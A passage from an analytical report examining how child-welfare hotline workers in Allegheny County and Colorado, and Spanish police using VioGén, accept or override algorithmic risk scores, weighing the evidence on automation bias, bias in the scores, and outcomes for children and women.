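Workers took the tool into account, screening in more of the riskiest calls than before and fewer of the low- and moderate-risk ones. The overall share of calls screened in stayed at about 45%, probably because the agency investigates as many families as it has staff for.

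Even with the approval rule, workers screened out a third of the calls labelled mandatory, and 43% of those labelled by mistake. The gap between the corresponding screen-in rates, 66% and 57%, understates how well workers told correct labels from mistaken ones. The 66% includes the mistaken labels, so the rate for correct labels must have been higher. If it matched the 71% for all calls with a truly high placement score, the gap would be 14 points, and a little over a third of the labels would have been mistakes.

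More than half of the families with a mistaken label were investigated, but not necessarily because of automation bias. If the fault raised a family's placement score from 16 to 18, the family was still riskier than most, and workers might have screened in the call without the label.

Workers were better at spotting scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60% of those the tool had underrated and around 30% of the rest. Scores that were too high made little difference to their decisions except in the top range. Workers therefore had a good chance of noticing when the software had missed a child's history, but families with inflated scores in the middle of the range had no comparable protection.

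The results of the investigations seemed to support the workers' choices. Among the families that workers had screened in from the 11-to-15 range, the agency opened a case for more than half of those who were underrated and 15% of the others. Across all investigations, the share that led to a new case rose from 18% before launch to 21% after, and the share connected to a case already open rose from 19% to 23%.

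### How much the fault can prove

Besides the faulty queries, later changes to the records also caused mismatches. The recalculated scores used records as they stood later, and by then the county might have changed its view of who in the household was the suspected perpetrator. An investigation could cause such a change. If a worker screens in a call on a hunch and the investigator discovers that the mother's boyfriend has a criminal record, the recalculated score goes up, and it then looks as if the tool underrated the call and the worker caught the error. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes affected the scores less than the faulty queries did. They may be right, but their figures do not separate the two causes, and the record changes would inflate the most impressive results, including the share of underrated families with a new case.

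After the tool launched, workers screened in calls with a recalculated placement score of 18 or more at about the same rate whatever score the screen showed, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low. If the display made no difference to these calls, it is unclear why the share that workers screened in jumped in the month the tool arrived. Perhaps workers learned from the tool which histories it scores highly and then recognized those histories when the displayed score was too low. Later changes to the records could also explain the pattern, as could chance, since few scores were that far off.

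The recalculated score is also only the model's estimate with the right inputs, so a worker who overrides a faulty score and ends up agreeing with the recalculated one has only matched a working model. The study is good evidence that people can act as a backup when software breaks, but it does not show that they improve on software that works. Most bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city failed to do so.

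De-Arteaga and colleagues, who worked with county staff, suggest two reasons why the workers were an effective backup. The workers could catch the error without private information because they could open the original records, which still showed the missing history. They had also learned the job before the tool existed. Workers who have never screened calls without a score might not look as carefully, but the study has no data on them.

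### What a supervisor's approval does

ICE officers also had supervisors who could reverse them, but the officers almost never overrode a recommendation to detain, while Allegheny's workers overrode a third of the mandatory labels. One difference is that the hotline can send investigators to fewer than half of the families in the study, so every labelled call that a worker screens in takes an investigator away from another family. Supervisors manage the same shortage, so they may be glad to approve overrides.

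Requiring a supervisor's approval may protect the worker as well as burden her. Once a supervisor has agreed to a screen-out, two people have made the decision, and the worker can point to the approval if the child later comes to harm. On unlabelled calls, she may have nobody to share the blame with. If workers value this protection, needing a signature to override is less of a burden than it looks.

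The data cannot confirm this, because they show only how each call ended. A worker who wanted to screen out a labelled call may have asked and been refused, or decided asking was not worth the trouble. In either case, the records show agreement with the tool.

Blame also works differently here than in a bail court, where voters rarely learn that a harmless person was jailed. Saxena and Guha note that child welfare agencies face public anger both for taking children from their parents and for leaving children at home who later die. A worker therefore has reason to fear both mistakes, though a screened-out call about a child who later dies is probably the easiest to trace back to her.

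### Race, and workers who did not trust the score

In Kentucky and Virginia, judges tended to be harsher with Black defendants than with white defendants who had the same score. Allegheny's overrides seem to have had the opposite effect. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), whose study Saxena and Guha summarize, found that the tool's decisions would have been racially biased and that workers reduced the bias by overriding erroneous decisions. Saxena and Guha call this ironic because the county introduced the tool partly to curb the workers' biases.

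A smaller racial gap does not by itself show that workers used good judgment. Suppose a tool acting alone would screen in 60% of Black children and 30% of white children. Workers ignore it in a random half of cases and draw lots instead, screening in 45% of children of either race. The rates become 52.5% and 37.5%, and the gap falls from 30 points to 15 even though the workers exercised no judgment about any family. The case for the workers therefore depends on whether the decisions they overrode were errors. If errors are defined by placement, the answer will reflect any bias in past placements.

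The gap also depends on the cutoff researchers choose for the tool. They have to choose one to work out what the tool would have done, because the county never let it decide alone and most scores came with no instruction. The Dane County trial had a similar difficulty, because the tool's recommendations there were much stricter than the judge's decisions.

De-Arteaga and colleagues instead compared the periods before and after launch. After launch, workers screened in a slightly smaller share of calls about Black children and a slightly larger share of calls about white children. Among calls with a recalculated placement score of 18 or more, the share rose for both groups, and slightly more for white children. Neither result conflicts with Cheng and colleagues' finding, because a tool that would have widened the gap on its own could have left it roughly unchanged, or a little smaller, once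 workers were free to depart from its scores.

The workers' decisions on those high-scoring calls did not vary with how poor the family's neighbourhood was, either. This is reassuring about how workers respond to a high score, but it leaves open whether poor families are more likely to get one.

Interviews help explain the overrides. According to Saxena and Guha's summary, Kawakami and colleagues (2022) found that the county gave hotline workers little information about how the tool worked. Workers considered it unreliable because it behaved unexpectedly, and they made a collaborative "game" of learning more about it.

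Their distrust may have been useful, because the tool produced wrong scores for part of the time it was in use, and workers who took it less seriously had more reason to check the records. But distrust is an unreliable safeguard, because a worker who distrusts every score will also override correct ones. The game has a similar drawback. Someone who has learned to predict the score can notice when it looks wrong, but she may also start judging families the way the tool scores them.

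Listing the inputs behind each score on the screen might not have solved the problem. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the list might have helped workers spot the fault sooner. But workers might equally have trusted the list and stopped opening the original records, in which case the false zeros would have misled them.

### The county's defence

Erin Dalton, who directs the county's human services department, defends the tool. NCJA quotes her as saying that nobody should have to make 14,000 to 16,000 screening decisions a year with "incredibly imperfect information". Officials also stress that workers can override the score. Dalton's argument has force, because the caller may know very little and a worker has limited time to search hundreds of items of data. It supports giving workers a summary of the records, but it doesn't settle whether they should need permission to disagree with that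 summary.

The county has been unusually open about its tool, letting outsiders study the fault and paying for independent evaluations. In one of these, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County*, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2023) judge a later version by whether workers screen in more of the higher-risk children, whether those investigations lead to further action, and whether repeat referrals and removals fall over time.

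Some of these measures are stronger evidence than others. If the score helps define who is at higher risk, the first measure mostly tests whether workers follow the score. Further action is a better test because, according to Child Welfare Monitor, investigators never see the score and so cannot simply act on it. A fall in removals could mean either that families got help in time or that the agency overlooked children who needed to be removed.

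The Allegheny County Department of Human Services has also answered its critics with a research review, *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare*, which focuses on the causal effects of this tool and similar ones and contrasts them with perceived effects. Critics who argue only from how a model is built can fairly be asked for evidence of its effects. A biased model can have little effect if workers override it, as Cheng and colleagues' results suggest. But then the workers deserve much of the credit, and a county that made overrides harder could not expect the same effects. A trial gives firmer evidence when it randomly assigns whether child-protection teams can use the scores, as one in Colorado did.

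### The disability inquiry and federal grants

Route Fifty's *HHS wants states to use more predictive analytics in child welfare* (2026) says the Justice Department was reportedly scrutinizing Allegheny's tool in 2023. PMC Intelligence Desk describes a federal disability-discrimination inquiry that began in 2022 and had produced no public findings by July 2026. PMC Intelligence Desk is hostile to the tool, which is a reason for caution about its account of the inquiry's current status, and no official statement seems to confirm that status.

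The concern about disability comes from the tool's inputs. PMC Intelligence Desk reports that these have at times included diagnoses such as schizophrenia and mood disorders, as well as data on Supplemental Security Income, a federal benefit for people on low incomes who are disabled or elderly. Such records might predict placement because some of these parents struggle to care for a child, and also might do so because agencies have been too quick to remove children from disabled parents. A model trained on placements gives the same high score in either case.

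Meanwhile, another part of the federal government, the Administration for Children and Families in the Department of Health and Human Services, is paying for more such tools. Its *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (March 2026) argues that the checklists most agencies fill in by hand are slow and have "minimal predictive accuracy", and that automated models are more accurate and consistent. It cites randomized and quasi-experimental studies as showing "potential" to improve child safety and reduce disparities, which is a weaker claim than saying the tools have done so.

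Few agencies have tried predictive models. The state government technology news site StateScoop reported that 21 state and local agencies attended an ACF roundtable on the models, but only four of the states represented had counties using them. Saxena and Guha list Illinois, Los Angeles County and Oregon among the places that had shut down predictive programs by June 2022.

On May 28, 2026, the Administration for Children and Families' *ACF Announces $6 Million for States to Pilot Predictive Analytics* (2026) invited state, territorial and tribal agencies to apply for funding. Assistant Secretary Alex Adams said he wanted to extend to whole states what counties had tested. The agency's formal notice, *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants* (2026), offered ten awards of $400,000 to $600,000 for three-year projects. Its areas of interest include hotline decisions, staff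 workloads and matching children to foster homes, so not every project will create a hotline screening tool like Allegheny's.

ACF announced the recipients in August. OFA Peer TA's *ACF Awards $6 Million to 10 Jurisdictions* (2026) lists Indiana, Missouri, Nebraska, New Jersey, North Carolina, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, the District of Columbia and the Muscogee (Creek) Nation. Pennsylvania is not among them. The projects were due to start on September 30.

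Officials promise that people will stay in charge. Oklahoma's child welfare director, Michael Williams, said in Tulsa Today's *OKDHS Secures $600K Federal Grant* (2026) that data would "never replace" his staff's experience and judgment. Nebraska plans to build its own system instead of buying one, according to Nebraska DHHS's *Nebraska Selected for Federal Grant to Advance Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare* (2026). That should at least make it easier for the agency to find and admit a fault like Allegheny's.

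In its notice, the federal government asks each agency to explain how it will set its risk thresholds, including "opportunities for clinical overrides". The agency decides whether an override takes one click, a written reason or a supervisor's signature. If it records only the final decision, it can't later tell whether a worker agreed with the score or gave up on getting approval to override it.

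Checking for racial bias may be harder still. The notice calls for applicants to show experience in bias mitigation but bars them from spending the money on diversity, equity and inclusion activities, including research. An agency hoping to repeat Cheng and colleagues' comparison of the tool with its workers might reasonably be unsure whether the grant would pay for it.

Staff turnover is another risk. The notice gives high turnover as a reason not to rely on professional judgment alone. But as workers leave, the county will also lose those who learned to screen calls without a score. Allegheny's workers had that experience when they caught the tool's mistakes.

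## Voluntary use of scores by Colorado child-protection teams

Colorado's child-protection workers use tools much like Allegheny County's. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services names Larimer, Arapahoe and Douglas as counties that have them. In the two county agencies that researchers have studied most closely, the score triggers no action, so strictly speaking there is no recommendation to override, and workers don't need a supervisor's approval to disagree with the score.

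Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, report a randomized trial in one of Colorado's largest counties, which they do not name. Each weekday morning, three or four teams review new hotline reports. A team has about five social workers, including at least one supervisor. One member looks up the family's history while another takes notes, and the team must decide unanimously whether to send an investigator. Teams send an investigator in about 30% of cases, and the other families often never learn that anyone reported them.

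As in Allegheny, the tool predicts the chance that a child will be removed from home within two years. That chance is below 0.5% at a score of 1, 14% at a score of 15 and 48% at a score of 20. The prediction is based mostly on the family's past dealings with the agency. Workers could look up nearly all of that history themselves, so the score mainly saved them the work of combining it.

The tool has no data on the new allegation, which often determines whether the agency should investigate. State law requires an investigation when there is a clear allegation of sexual abuse, even if the child has no history. A family with a long history may score 20, but the agency should not investigate if the caller describes something other than abuse or neglect.

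### Measuring harm with hospital records

From November 2020 to March 2022, Grimon and Mills randomly assigned households to a group whose scores the team could see or to a control group. Teams opened the tool for both groups, but it showed no score for control families. Managers encouraged workers to consult the scores but did not require it. The main analysis covers 4,681 children. Teams wrote down the score for 73% of the children whose scores were available, so they consulted the tool at least that often.

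Grimon and Mills judged the teams by linking the children to hospital and emergency-room records from across the state, rather than by later removals. Removals are the tool's own outcome proxy, and a team that investigated every high scorer would probably have looked good by that measure. The agency does not write the hospital records, and a child with a broken arm appears in them whether or not an investigator ever visited, which avoids much of the selective-labels problem.

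Their *harm index* combines six counts for each child: urgent visits, injuries, avoidable emergency visits, exposure to drugs or alcohol, intentional injuries, and diagnoses of maltreatment. They put the counts on a common scale and average them, so that the control group has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They exclude the first 30 days after a report because an investigator may send a child to a doctor for an old problem.

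The index is still a proxy, because children get hurt in good homes and a neglected child may never see a doctor. Parents who fear the agency might also avoid hospitals, which would look like an improvement. But total hospital visits barely changed and less urgent visits did not fall, so avoidance probably does not explain the result, although both estimates are imprecise.

### Fewer injuries from the same number of investigations

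| Outcome | Control group | Change when teams could see the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm index | 0 | −0.05 standard deviations | 0.046 |
| Injury admissions per child | 0.166 | −21% | 0.068 |
| Urgent visits per child | 0.543 | −13% | 0.112 |
| Children in the worst 1% of the harm index | 1.5% | −0.9 percentage points | 0.004 |

The 21% fall in injuries is the most striking result, but its 90% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 39%. All six parts of the index improved, but none of the changes is statistically significant at the 5% level on its own.

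Teams achieved this without investigating more families or investigating high-scoring children more often. In both groups, the chance of an investigation was about the same at every score, even though higher scores predicted more harm.

Much of the improvement may come from very few children. Grimon and Mills estimate that about 20 fewer children fell into the worst 1%, where harm ranged from 2.6 to 29 standard deviations above the mean. If each of those children avoided about 6 standard deviations of harm, they would account for the whole average effect. A handful of families could therefore change the estimate a good deal. This does not make the result wrong, since preventing a few terrible cases is the agency's main job.

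Two other results suggest that teams chose better with the scores. Among children whom teams left alone, later harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower when the score was available (just short of significance at the 5% level). Investigators, who did not see the scores, found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when teams had the score, compared with 6% in the control group.

### Risk and the benefit of a visit

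Grimon and Mills suggest that the score helped workers who did not follow it because it gave them a quick summary of the past and freed them to think about the present. When scores were available, teams mentioned siblings or custody in their notes, and used words such as "new", "prior" and "immediate", each about 4 percentage points more often. The gains were concentrated in difficult cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes.

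They also suggest that workers were weighing how much good an investigation would do, which can differ from how much danger a child is in. Suppose a team can investigate only one of two families:

| | Score | Chance of serious harm without an investigation | Chance with one | Harm prevented per 100 such families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family A | 19 | 30% | 28% | 2 |
| Family B | 5 | 12% | 4% | 8 |

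Family A has years of history, and a social worker already visits every week, so another investigator would add little. Family B has almost no history, but the mother's new boyfriend has started hitting her son and nobody from the agency knows him. A team that ranked families by risk would choose Family A, while a team that ranked them by benefit would choose Family B and prevent four times as much harm.

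Something like this may well happen in the trial county, where the agency had already investigated 30% of the children with the highest score in the previous year. But nobody measured how much a visit would benefit any particular family. The legal rules would also weaken the link between scores and investigations, even if workers never thought about benefits.

Another possibility, which Grimon and Mills cannot rule out, is that any number on the screen would have reminded workers to think about the family's history.

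### Would a mandatory threshold have done better?

A manager who sees the flat investigation rates might require teams to investigate the highest-scoring cases. This rule would change only the cases that teams would otherwise not investigate, so Grimon and Mills looked at what happened to the children in those cases.

Among children with a score of 20 whom teams did not investigate, harm averaged almost 0.6 standard deviations above the mean in the control group, but only 0.1 above when teams could see the score. Teams without scores were therefore missing some children who came to serious harm, and a mandatory rule might have caught them. Teams that could see the scores seem to have found most of these children themselves, so the rule would mainly have sent investigators to children who went on to suffer about average harm.

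This argument holds only if the harm remaining among these children indicates how much harm a rule could prevent. That is doubtful by the paper's own logic, because a child at average risk may still benefit greatly from a visit. The argument also depends on teams handling their other cases just as well with fewer investigators available.

The samples are also small. About 1,320 children scored between 16 and 20. If they were spread evenly over those five scores, only about 90 children in each group scored 20 and were not investigated. The drop in harm among these children has a p-value of 0.07.

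Grimon and Mills also estimated what would happen if the tool made every decision, with investigators going to the 30% of children with the highest scores. The law did not allow them to try this, so they worked it out from the control group:

| What the team did | What the rule would do | Harm assumed under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated | Investigate | As recorded |
| Left alone | Leave alone | As recorded |
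| Investigated | Leave alone | As recorded, as if the visit had made no difference |
| Left alone | Investigate | As recorded, minus an assumed benefit from the visit |

These assumptions favor the tool, because under them cancelling a team's investigation never harms anyone. Even so, children did slightly better with teams that saw the score than they would have under the rule, though the difference was not statistically significant. This held for any assumed benefit smaller than one standard deviation. For comparison, children who went into foster care differed from other children by only about half a standard deviation.

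The paper's abstract overstates the result when it says that people and the algorithm together "would outperform" automation in efficiency. The two tied, but on terms that favour the tool, so the workers still did respectably, especially compared with the bail judges whose overrides mostly did worse than the score.

### Small groups and ties to the developers

The claims about race need more caution, partly because only 170 of the children were Black. In the control group, Black children with below-median scores were about 43 percentage points more likely to face an investigation than other low-scoring children, and the gap almost vanished when teams could see the scores. But some groups in this comparison may have as few as 23 children. When Grimon and Mills used the full range of scores, as they had planned before the trial, the estimated reduction in the gap was about half as large and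 could easily have been due to chance.

Gaps in harm also appeared to shrink by 55% to 82% for Black, Hispanic and low-income children and for girls, but none of these changes was statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant result for the four groups together, which the researchers later traced to a software error.

There is somewhat better evidence that human judgment limited the tool's disparities. Under the hypothetical rule, the agency would have investigated significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than teams did without scores.

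Grimon and Mills describe themselves as independent of the tool's developers, but the two groups worked closely together. Rhema Vaithianathan and colleagues at the Centre for Social Data Analytics in New Zealand built the tool, and the centre supplied the scores and the record of which families were in which group. Vaithianathan also helps lead the research program that includes the study. A coding error at the implementing partner disrupted the random assignment for some families, and the researchers dropped or adjusted for the affected cases.

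The trial was registered in advance and used outside hospital data, which limits how far these ties could have influenced the results. But the registered plan listed the separate hospital outcomes without saying how to combine them, and it did not include the test on the worst 1%.

### What caseworkers said in Douglas County

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) uses verbatim transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, covering 207 reports to the child welfare agency. Teams could see risk scores for only some of these reports.

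The families do not overlap with those in the trial by Grimon and Mills, who mention Douglas County as a place that used an earlier version of the tool. The transcripts come from a separate trial in that county. The Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County* (2019) describes this separate trial as independent. None of the transcript study's researchers helped develop the tool.

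Douglas County told its workers to discuss each case and reach an initial view before opening the score. If the score agreed with their view, they said so and moved on. The researchers never saw anyone question a score that supported the team's decision.

Workers found scores in the middle of the range unhelpful and paid more attention to very high and very low ones. One worker called a 12 "a very neutral number", and another called mid-range scores "useless". The screen also showed the percentage of children at each score who went into foster care, but the teams discussed only the score.

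When an extreme score conflicted with the team's judgment, workers usually explained it away. They argued that the tool gave too much weight to old reports, or to a parent's drinking, and had no information about the current situation. One team screened out a family with a score of 19 because the concerns were "from the past" and the agency had already investigated them. In other cases, workers pointed out that a family already had a social worker.

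Some of these explanations were reasonable, since the tool did ignore the new allegation. Others were guesses. For example, workers expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, but the Douglas County tool did not use criminal records.

Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision. In one, a team had decided to screen out a physical abuse report because the evidence about a child's cuts was unclear. After seeing a score of 16, a worker urged the others to take the uncertainty seriously. In the other, a score of 20 led a team to send a new allegation of sexual abuse to colleagues who were already reviewing an earlier report about the child. Across the transcripts, scores were not significantly associated with screening decisions (p = 0.72), though a sample this small could easily miss a modest association.

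Teams did not need approval to disagree with a high score, but one team still feared that a supervisor would later reverse its screen-out "because of the score". Such fears seem to have been rare, and the researchers found no sign that workers expected routine pushback.

### Can both accounts be right?

Using the scores seems to have protected children in one county, while workers in the other mostly found reasons to disregard them. But neither study found that teams investigated high-scoring children more often.

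The timing of the score probably matters a lot. Teams in the trial county usually saw it after hearing the caller's account but before discussing the case, so it could affect which questions they asked. Douglas County's teams saw it after they had decided, when it could only support or contradict their decision, and people rarely like to reopen a decision they have just agreed on.

The transcripts also cast some doubt on how Grimon and Mills interpret the teams' notes. Grimon and Mills treat words like "prior", "past" and "history" as signs that workers were thinking harder about how a family had changed. But a Douglas County worker who dismissed a score of 19 because the problems were in the past would have used the same words, so counting them cannot show whether a team was using the family's history or justifying a decision to dismiss the score.

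Perhaps only a few decisions needed to change. The drop in the worst 1% amounts to fewer than one child in a hundred, and Douglas County's teams changed two decisions, both about serious allegations. A similar number of well-chosen changes in the trial county might have prevented a lot of harm while barely affecting the overall investigation rates. This is speculative, and the transcript study has no data on what happened to the children afterwards.

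Workers' experience with the tool may also affect how they use the score. The researchers recorded the Douglas County meetings soon after the county began using the tool, and some workers admitted that they had not read the training materials. In the trial county, supervisors still correctly remembered at the end of the trial that the score summarized only a family's history.

Results from other places are mixed. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a similar tool in a large county in the western United States, where morning teams could see the score and afternoon teams could not. They report that access to the score modestly reduced investigations of low-risk families, but that the effects faded over time. Their evidence is weaker than a randomized trial's because they had no reliable record of which cases went to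 morning teams before the tool arrived. Vaithianathan also led the development of Colorado's tools.

Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, found a stronger response to high scores in a randomized evaluation of 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County. When supervisors could see the score, foster-care placements and services increased for the children at highest predicted risk, and later reports of maltreatment fell. The supervisors there were deciding which cases needed closer scrutiny, and a family's history may be a better guide to that decision than to whether a new allegation justifies a first visit.

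## Police and domestic-violence risk scores in Spain

Spanish police must compute a risk score for every woman who reports violence by a husband, boyfriend or former partner. They may override the score only to give her more protection, whereas Colorado's child-protection teams were free to disregard their score.

The Interior Ministry has run the system, called VioGén, since July 2007 in all of Spain except Catalonia and the Basque Country. The ministry's current rulebook, Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), reports more than seven million assessments of some 831,500 women.

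### From the interview to a level of protection

An officer interviews the woman and fills in a form. The version introduced in 2019 has 35 indicators, such as whether the man used a weapon, whether his threats have escalated in the past six months and whether she has told him she wants to leave. The officer is supposed to check her answers against witnesses, relatives and police files. The software adds up the weights of the indicators the officer marked as present, and the total determines the risk level.

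*The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, gives the cutoffs for an earlier form, which police began using in 2016.

| Level | Points on the 2016 form | Share of active cases in 2021 | Typical police protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible ("not appreciated") | Up to 9.4 | 45.3% | Mainly follow-up calls |
| Low | 9.4 to 21.9 | 41.8% | Mainly follow-up calls |
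| Medium | 21.9 to 34.7 | 12.0% | Patrols near her home, monitoring of the man |
| High | 34.7 to 45.3 | 0.8% | The same, more intensively |
| Extreme | Above 45.3 | 0.02% | Round-the-clock guard |

The designers wanted cutoffs that would miss few women who would be attacked again, place most of the most serious cases in the upper levels, and match the size of each group to available police resources. The cutoffs are therefore partly a budget decision, just as Kentucky's cutoff for release was a political one.

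The score is a sum, so an indicator that the officer marks "don't know" presumably adds nothing. A rushed interview or a frightened witness would then make a woman look safer. In a New York Times investigation that The Star republished in 2024, a woman from a village in southern Spain said officers repeatedly rated her low risk because she was too afraid and ashamed to tell them everything. After she found a specialist lawyer, her risk level rose to extreme.

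The outcome proxy is a repeat report to the police. To build the 2016 form, the developers took 3,907 women who had reported violence in the autumn of 2015 and followed their cases until the end of April 2016. They fitted the model on 60% of the sample and tested it on the rest. But in a national survey that Eticas cites, only 21.7% of women who had suffered such violence had reported the man. If a woman rated low risk gets a follow-up call and does not report again, her rating would look correct even if the beatings continued.

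### An override in one direction

Under the 2025 rules, an officer may raise the level if she thinks the woman needs better protection and has noticed signs that the form does not cover. The clause does not require a supervisor's approval. The officer may raise the level again at each later assessment but may never lower it. The rulebook says the officer takes the final decision, "in agreement or disagreement" with the system, but she can act on a disagreement only when she thinks the level is too low.

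An officer who raises the risk level still commits her own unit, or another one, to more work, because each level carries compulsory protection measures. If the unit lacks the staff, she has to tell her superiors and record the problem.

The upward-only rule is older than the 2025 text. *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (Catanzaro, 2020) mentions officers raising scores but not lowering them, and Eticas stated in 2022 that officers could not lower a score. One earlier case suggests the rule may not always have applied. *Actuaciones del Cuerpo Nacional de Policía en violencia de género* (Del Pozo Pérez, 2023) describes a woman whom the software rated low risk and for whom officers recorded "not appreciated", one level lower. The description closely matches the case of Stefany González Escarraman, whose husband killed her in 2016, but in the Times's account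 the software itself produced the lower rating.

If Del Pozo Pérez is right, officers in 2016 were either allowed to lower a risk level or broke the rule. The rule could have changed with either of two new protocols, one dated August 17, 2016 (Congreso de los Diputados, 2017, a government answer to parliament) and the next dated March 13, 2019 (Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad, *Instrucción 5/2021*, 2021). It is uncertain whether or when the rule changed.

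### Where the 95% figure comes from

Nearly every account of VioGén mentions that officers keep the automatic score about 95% of the time. Eticas traces the figure to Zurita Bayona's 2014 doctoral thesis at the Autonomous University of Madrid, and Catanzaro credits "a 2014 study". In 2024 the Times attributed the same number to officials. In January 2025, The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) described it as something the Times had "found".

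Perhaps the officials had newer data that gave the same result. Otherwise, they were citing a figure from 2014, and the ministry has replaced the system's form more than once since then. Eticas also misstates the figure at one point, writing that 95% of officers left the score unchanged. The figure counts cases, so a few officers could have made most of the changes.

A rule that lets officers raise the software's risk level but not lower it makes a high acceptance rate hard to interpret. Suppose officers judge 100 cases before seeing the software's ratings, and they agree with it in 80 cases, would go higher in 5 and would go lower in 15. The recorded acceptance rate will be 95%, even though the officers disagreed with a fifth of the ratings. If officers could still lower a level when Zurita Bayona collected the data, the acceptance rate in that data would be stronger evidence that they agreed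 with the software or deferred to it.

An officer who disagrees with the score can also change it without an override, because she fills in the form that produces it. The 2025 rules let her complete the form as many times as necessary within 72 hours, and only the last version goes into the file. The repeats are meant to replace "don't know" with real answers, but an officer who dislikes the result could also change a doubtful "yes".

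### Why officers might leave the level alone

The simplest explanation is that officers agree with the score. It is built from the officer's own answers, so it already reflects most of what she knows, and she may seldom have anything to add. To test this, researchers would need to know what officers thought before they saw the risk level. Ujué Agudo, who studies how AI influences decisions, suggested to the Times that people should commit to a view first, as Douglas County's teams did.

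There is some evidence that heavy workloads lead officers to rely more on the automatic score. Eticas cites a 2020 paper by Estévez Mendoza for the observation that this happened when the pandemic added to their work, though it gives no numbers. The pandemic also cannot explain a figure from 2014. A police union told the Times that in some places one officer is responsible for more than 100 women. That leaves little time to look for signs outside the form, and raising a risk level would add to the officer's work.

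Training is limited. Eticas counted only about 2,000 specialists in domestic violence among the 27,000 officers involved in VioGén. Specialists might override scores more often, but the shortage does not show that they would. They might also conduct better interviews, get more accurate scores and have less reason to change them.

Fear of blame could lead officers to raise risk levels or to leave them unchanged. An officer who raises a level is unlikely to be criticised if nothing happens, whereas one who leaves it low may have to answer for a death. On that reasoning, frightened officers would raise levels constantly, and would leave them unchanged only if the score protected them from blame. Susana Pavlou, who co-wrote a European Union report covering VioGén, thinks it does, telling the Times that the algorithm "kind of absolves the police of any responsibility". No study seems to have tested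 this on Spanish officers.

None of this establishes automation bias, because the 95% figure includes every case in which the score was right.

### Women killed after a low rating

The Interior Ministry told the Times that 247 of the 990 women killed by a partner or former partner since 2007 had received a VioGén score. The other three-quarters had never entered the system. The ministry would not disclose the 247 scores, so the newspaper used reports that a judicial agency had released almost every year from 2010 to 2022. The reports gave the risk levels of 98 women who were later killed, 55 of whom had been rated negligible or low.

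Of the 98 women killed, 56% had been rated negligible or low. About 83% of active cases were in those two levels at the time of the investigation, so if the score had carried no information about homicide, roughly 81 of the 98 would have been rated that low. On these figures, women rated medium or above were killed at almost four times the rate of the others. Using the 2015 caseload, when 94% of cases were in the two lowest levels, the ratio would be nearly 13. Neither ratio is reliable, because a snapshot of active cases differs from the levels women receive when they first report, and the 98 women may not be typical of the 247.

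Police protection also distorts the percentage of killed women who had been rated low. Suppose that, without protection, 100 women would be killed, 40 of them rated low and 60 rated higher. If protection saves half of the higher-rated women, 70 die, and the 40 rated low make up 57% of the deaths. Better protection for the higher-rated women would raise that percentage, even though the score was no worse.

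The same problem affects repeat reports. In the ministry's figures, 8% of women rated negligible risk and 14% of those rated low reported further harm, a difference in the expected direction. But if 14% of women rated medium also reported further harm, the score could have failed to separate them from the low group, or the patrols could have prevented some of the harm.

The ministry made some of these points in its reply to the Times. It objected that some of the homicides happened more than a year after the first assessment and that a different partner committed others. It also called VioGén's reduction of violence an "incontestable fact", citing a fall in repeat attacks from 40% of cases to 15%. That is hard to accept without a comparison group, because Spain's laws and courts changed over the same years, and the kinds of cases women reported probably did too. Researchers whom Eticas cites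 consider such a group impossible for legal and ethical reasons.

The developers' own validation studies report more modest results. Catanzaro gives an *area under the curve* of between 0.658 and 0.8. This is the chance that a randomly chosen woman who was attacked again had a higher score than a randomly chosen woman who was not, so 0.5 would be no better than chance. It measures how well the scores rank women, but not whether the cutoffs are sensible. Eticas points out that most of this research was done by people who were involved in building VioGén or had ties to the ministry and police.

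In March 2019 the ministry added a second calculation for the risk of homicide, which can raise the level automatically. In the developers' study, it flagged 84% of the women who were killed and wrongly flagged 40% of the rest. By the ministry's count, about three in every 10,000 women who report violence are later killed. If a scale performed equally well on ordinary cases, then for every 10,000 women it would flag two or three of those later killed and about 4,000 others. The police cannot guard 4,000 women, so even with a good homicide scale they would still have to make most of the decision themselves.

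### How a score passes from the police to the judge

The officer's report goes to a prosecutor and a judge, and the judge may be deciding whether to order the man to stay away. Escarraman went to the police near Seville after her husband punched and choked her. The next day a judge refused her a restraining order, and about a month later her husband stabbed her to death.

In September 2020, Spain's National Court held the Interior Ministry liable for what appears to be this death. Del Pozo Pérez quotes the judge's reasons for refusal from that judgment. The spouses gave conflicting accounts and both had injury reports. The husband had no criminal record, and the officers had rated the risk as "not appreciated". The prosecutor had also recommended refusal.

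In Del Pozo Pérez's reading of the judgment, the officers had left crucial facts out of the form: the man had a record of violence against women, the children had been present, and his wife alleged sexual violence. The omission of his record therefore probably lowered the score and also gave the judge a separate reason to refuse the order. US appeal courts ask judges for reasons beyond the score, but such a requirement would not have caught this mistake, because the judge gave several such reasons.

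The officers could cite the software's rating in their defence, and the judge could cite the rating received from the officers. The National Court nevertheless described a chain of events that included the husband's act, the judge's refusal and the officers' failure to recognise the danger. The score did not excuse the police in that court, because they had supplied the answers it was based on. The state was held accountable to the family, but only four years after the killing.

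In a 2018 case in Castellón, a judge refused a mother's request to stop her husband from seeing their two daughters, partly because of a low risk score. Catanzaro reports that the father killed both girls seven months later. The score measured the risk of a new assault on the mother, but the judge used it to make a decision about the children.

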